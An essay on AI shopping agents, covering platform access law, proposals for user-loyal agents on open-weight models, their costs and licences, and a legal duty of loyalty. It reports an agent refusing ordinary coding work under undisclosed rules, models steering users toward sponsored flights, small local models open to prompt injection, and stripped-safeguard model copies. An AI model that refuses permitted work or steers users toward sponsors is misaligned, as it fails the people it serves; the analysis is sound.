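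Amazon's marketplace is also on the list, so Amazon must let a third party authorised by a user receive that user's data continuously and free of charge. With the shoe buyer's permission, an agent's maker could ask for past orders and learn which sizes and brands the buyer prefers. The duty covers only data, so Amazon could hand over the order history and still refuse to let the agent place the next order.

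The Commission has gone furthest in compelling access on phones. On 16 July 2026 it told Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android's features as its own assistant, Gemini. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. If the measures let a rival agent operate other apps as Gemini does, the agent could open a shop's app and fill the basket. But they bind only Google, so the shop could still block the agent inside its own app.

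## The proposal for user-controlled agents on open models

A right of access can let an agent use a shop or a messaging service, but it doesn't make the agent work for its user. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect large platforms to control most personal agents unless researchers, developers and governments intervene. They want agents that answer only to their users and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, preferably with an open-weight model.

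### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues describe three ways in which intermediaries differ:

- Whom they act for. A representative acts for one side, as a lawyer does, while a go-between such as a matchmaker deals with both.
- Whose interests they advance. An intermediary may serve the people it connects, or extract value from them for itself or someone else.
- How much they shape the dealings. A telephone line carries any conversation, but a marketplace decides which products a search returns and how people may pay.

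Amazon's marketplace stands between buyers and sellers, earns money from both, and largely sets the terms on which they meet. A platform agent would do the same. An agent advocate would represent one person and pursue only that person's interests. It would still influence what the user buys, because a user who asks for running shoes would see only the pairs the agent picks out.

OpenAI's dots fall somewhere between these two extremes, because subscribers pay for them but OpenAI also sells advertising and hosts agents for businesses.

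Platforms have several advantages in supplying agents. They already have users and records of what those users do, and they have invested billions in AI that they need to earn back. They also want to prevent a rival's agent from coming between them and their customers. If a small company builds a better agent, a platform can buy the company or undercut its price. Kapoor and colleagues add that OpenAI and other young AI companies want to become platforms themselves, so users may end up with a platform agent even if a newcomer succeeds.

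Events since 2025 mostly fit this forecast. Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp and excluded other assistants, and OpenAI put dots into ChatGPT and hired OpenClaw's founder. OpenClaw spread without a platform's support, but Meta AI had far more potential users as soon as it appeared in WhatsApp.

### The four expected harms

Kapoor and colleagues first predict that surveillance will do more damage. Today's recommendation systems rely on statistics about billions of people, and most people ignore most targeted adverts. An agent that has read someone's email and handled their purchases for years could tailor its persuasion to that person. Even without such a history, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight far more often when it was told the user was rich.

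Platforms could also design the market in their own favour by making their agents prefer the platform's products or those of sellers who advertise. This harm has the best evidence, since most models in the flight experiment favoured the sponsor. Shoppers can catch some of this bias today by checking other shops, but they will do so less once an agent shops for them. Switching would also get harder, because a new agent would have no information about them.

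An agent that reads the web for its user also decides what the user hears about and in what tone. Kapoor and colleagues think this could gradually change people's beliefs and desires. This claim is more speculative, because the shopping experiments measured single choices and could not have detected a slow change.

The last harm is that a company can train its agent to refuse certain tasks. This enforces a rule before anyone can break it, whether or not the rule is legitimate. The board game developer whose coding agent began refusing work could not find out what the rule was.

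### Credentials, clearinghouses and a duty to admit agents

Kapoor and colleagues propose that democratic governments fund capable public models and affordable computing to run them. They expect small companies to build most agents, using models that no platform controls, and few people to build their own.

Those agents would need common protocols to deal with each other, and credentials to show that they meet minimum standards. A credential would list the agent's architecture, main capabilities, tools and the kinds of action it can take. It would also include an identifier, probably anonymised, linking the agent to an accountable person or company. It could certify that the agent has a duty to put its user first.

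Clearinghouses would mediate between agents that trade with each other. If the shoe buyer's agent negotiated with a shop's agent, their messages would probably pass through an independent server. The clearinghouse would check both agents' credentials, guard against prompt injection, collusion and fraud, and take complaints from the buyer. Google's AP2 already supplies signed records of an order, but it doesn't screen the agents' messages or settle disputes.

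Credentials that reveal an agent's capabilities could help sellers identify buyers who are likely to overpay. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker model paid more and sold for less. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could restrict their agents to counterparties of equal ability, but a user with a weak agent might then be unable to deal with any large retailer.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that clearinghouses would become new platforms, because each would do one job, whereas platforms bundle many. But Visa and Mastercard also do essentially one job, and they can refuse agents and set fees. A clearinghouse that most shops relied on would have similar power unless users could choose between several clearinghouses.

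Regulation is the remaining remedy. Kapoor and colleagues suggest forbidding platforms from blocking agents on the pages people use, and perhaps requiring platforms to provide an API for authorised agents. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Such rules would go well beyond existing access law, which gives an agent's maker little help against most shops. They would also depend on the credentials, because a shop that must admit agents needs a way to tell honest ones from fraudulent ones.

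### Are closed APIs too fragile?

Kapoor and colleagues accept that OpenAI and Anthropic could support agent advocates through their APIs, but call this "too fragile a foundation for the future of the digital economy". Their first reason is that a company can reverse its strategy, as Anthropic did with OpenClaw and Windsurf.

In both cases, however, users could move to another supplier. Depending on one model company is therefore riskier than depending on several that compete. But those companies could stop competing for this business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their own agents to promote, so each has a reason to put independent agents at a disadvantage. Open-weight models limit how much they can do this, even for users who never run one, because agent makers could switch to them.

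The second reason is that users need a guarantee that their agent acts only for them. Open weights help in part, because a user can keep the same version for years and test it repeatedly. This would prevent surprises like the Gemini update that changed what agents bought in the mock shop. But nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights whose interests it serves. A developer could train an open model to favour certain brands, and users would have to find that out by experiment, as they would with a closed one.

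### Open-weight models in December 2026

Open models are now close enough to the best closed ones for most shopping. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and found an average gap of four months since January.

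The gap depends on the task. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo also vary widely:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (public, professional work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
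| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test of very long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Amazon designed the private test and had an interest in how Ergo compared with Kimi, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of Anthropic's models. Buying shoes is a short task, so the first row is probably the better guide. A three-month lag matters more in bargaining, where the result depends on how good the other side's agent is.

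Few companies make the strongest open models. In an October lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists four key open-weight releases for 2026, all from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu. Meta and the French company Mistral dominated the 2023 list. Nobody can take back downloaded weights, but a developer can stop releasing new ones. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that Chinese models have to comply with the Communist Party's rules. Ergo offers an alternative, but it lags about three months further behind.

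Ergo also comes from a company that blocks rival shopping agents. Kapoor and colleagues predicted that platforms would use their licences to stop open models from taking revenue from the platforms. Ergo's licence lets anyone use the model commercially in their own product, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), which mentions no ban on shopping agents. The licence requires human oversight for consequential decisions in areas such as credit and medicine, and forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards.

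The main licence limits apply to hosts, which run a model on their servers for other people. Under the licence of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot if their total revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Ergo's licence has the same threshold. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has reportedly used such agreements to get a share of hosts' revenue (Outlook Business). A user who runs Kimi K3 at home needs no agreement, but one who rents it from a large host depends on Moonshot's terms with that host.

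### What it costs to run one

The best open models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Ergo's smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data centre chips, or four of the newer GB300. If a B200 rented for $4 an hour, eight would cost about $23,000 a month.

Smaller models fit on ordinary hardware. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends Qwen3.6 27B for OpenClaw users whose graphics card has at least 24 GB of memory, and Qwen 3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B for those with 12 to 16 GB. OpenClaw now offers to install a model on a machine with as little as 8 GB of memory, but its guide, *Local models*, warns that a model that answers a short question may still fail as an agent. For "a comfortable agent loop", an older copy of the guide recommended two top-specification Mac Studios or similar equipment,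 at about $30,000, which would pay for twelve and a half years of Anthropic's $200-a-month plan.

Most people who want a strong open model will therefore rent it by the token. The table shows what a month would cost at Viticci's rate of use with OpenClaw, about 26 million tokens a day, without caching. Kimi's price comes from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and Ergo's is for Amazon's own cloud service.

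| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Heavy use, 30 days | One hundredth as much use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | $1 / $3 | $790 | $8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $1,600 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $3,200 | $32 |

At these prices, about 29 heavy users would have to share the $23,000 server to make it cheaper than buying tokens for Ergo. Caching can affect cost more than the choice of model does. Opus 5.5 cost $670 in the earlier example with 90% of the input cached, less than either open model costs here without caching. Someone who only shops occasionally could afford any of the three.

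Ergo reads only text, so a shopping agent using it would have to work from a page's code instead of screenshots. Kimi K3.1 Pro is multimodal, meaning it also accepts inputs such as images, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

A user who rents access to an open model again depends on a company that can refuse requests, but the user can get the same model elsewhere. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. When it released the weights a week later, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's price, so a customer Moonshot had turned away could use K3 that day. Other companies could not have offered a closed model without its maker's permission.

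### What the user gains

The biggest gain for a user who runs both the harness and an open model is that they can change the model or the host and keep the agent's memory. They can also see more, because the complete record of prompts and actions is on their own machine, and they can stop the agent by turning it off. Setting the goal gets somewhat easier, since no company can add hidden instructions to promote a sponsor, but the model still fills in what the user leaves vague. Undoing a purchase gets no easier, because it still depends on the shop and the card issuer.

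Shops can still ban the agent, and banks can decline its payments. A self-hosted agent may be worse off here than a dot, because an individual can't negotiate with a retailer the way OpenAI can.

Running the model at home also makes the user responsible for its flaws. OpenClaw warns that local models lack the safety filters of hosted services, and that small or heavily compressed models are easier to hijack through prompt injection. Two small open-weight models showed this weakness in Microsoft's market. For weak models that can't handle all their tools, OpenClaw has a mode that removes several of them, including the browser, but this leaves the agent of little use for shopping.

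OpenClaw suggests keeping hosted models as a fallback, which creates a privacy risk. If the local model fails, the agent sends its next request, along with whatever it was reading, to a company such as Anthropic. Users who want to keep all their data on their own hardware have to do without the fallback.

### Objections to agent advocates

Many people will prefer a platform agent because it is easier to use. Kapoor and colleagues concede this but argue that even some risk from platform agents justifies moving towards advocates. That is a reason for governments to support advocates, but a busy person still needs a reason to use one. Their expectation that small companies will build advocates is a better answer. A company could rent Kimi K3.1 Pro and sell subscriptions to a simple app, so users would never have to deal with configuration files.

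Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will act in its user's interest. Models misunderstand instructions or follow them in unwanted ways, and an agent advocate built on the same technology will do so too. Kapoor and colleagues agree that the problem is far from solved. Their proposal removes the maker's reason to steer the user, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as always accepting the first offer, which costs the user money even if nobody profits from the design.

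The small companies might also change course. They need income, and commissions from shops will look attractive once they have users. A larger company might buy them, as Excite bought the maker of Jango. Open code and open weights give some protection because users can keep the last version they trust and other developers can continue the project. OpenClaw survived this way after its founder moved to OpenAI. Users of a hosted service with closed code would have neither option.

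Misuse is a more serious objection. A model company can watch for fraud and ban the people responsible, but nobody can withdraw an open model from a criminal who has a copy. Modified versions of Ergo without its safeguards were online within a day of its release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Developers can reduce such abilities before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut data about hacking from the model's training.

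Kapoor and colleagues propose defensive agents that would detect and intercept malicious ones. Credentials would help identify honest agents, but criminals would not apply for them. Kapoor and colleagues still say that, with suitable safeguards, agent advocates would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. This claim is too strong, because someone defrauded by an agent that nobody could switch off would lose. But capable open models already exist, so refusing to build agent advocates would not remove this risk.

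Finally, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Social networks are the clearest case, since a new one is useless until a person's friends have joined. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents can avoid this problem, and they are largely right about shopping, since an agent that compares shoe prices is useful even to its first user. But shops still have to give the agent access, and they may have little reason to do so while it has few users.

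### A legal duty of loyalty

A law could also require the company that provides an agent to be loyal to the user, whatever model the agent runs on. The company would then be a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first, as a trustee or lawyer must. Under US agency law, for example, a person who buys goods for someone else may not take a secret commission from the seller. The duty would have to fall on the company because software can't owe a legal duty.

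Researchers have worked on this idea for several years. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre and colleagues argued that developers should make loyalty to users a design goal and disclose conflicts of interest. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall and Shekman turned a fiduciary's legal duties into a procedure for designing and auditing a system. The designer identifies whom the system serves, works out their best interests, and checks that the system pursues those interests loyally and carefully. The Loyal Agents project, a collaboration between Stanford University and the US organisation Consumer Reports, is developing legal and technical methods for agents that serve consumers.

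Automated investment advice offers a precedent. In the US, companies that run robo-advisers, programs that manage people's savings, owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. In 2022 Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC found that Schwab's robo-adviser kept part of clients' money in cash, although its own data showed that this would lower their returns under most market conditions. Schwab earned money by lending out the cash. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

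A similar duty for shopping agents would cover an assistant that recommends an expensive sponsored flight when a cheaper one would do. It would not cover an agent that picks a product because it is in the top row, unless the law also required reasonable care. Makers might try to avoid either duty through their terms of service, as OpenAI's terms already make users responsible for what a dot does. The law would therefore have to limit what users can sign away, or at least require makers to explain each conflict of interest clearly before users agree.

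The law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection in 2019 to a similar proposal for social media companies. They doubted that a company could be loyal to users while its income depended on advertisers and its directors owed duties to shareholders. A subscription service could comply with a duty of loyalty more easily than Meta's Muse, which is meant to make money from a cut of transactions. A strict duty might require Muse to adopt a different business model.

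Enforcement would be difficult too, because users rarely notice that they have paid too much. The SEC can inspect an investment adviser's records, and a consumer regulator would need similar access to an agent's instructions and the options it rejected. The regulator could also run the kind of randomised test that Allouah and colleagues used, changing only which seller pays the agent's maker and checking whether the recommendations change.

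A duty of loyalty would protect people who use a closed agent and will never install an open model, who are probably the great majority of users. It would do little for someone who runs OpenClaw on their own computer, because no company manages the agent for them. That user has more control over the agent but would have to find its mistakes and bear the consequences alone.
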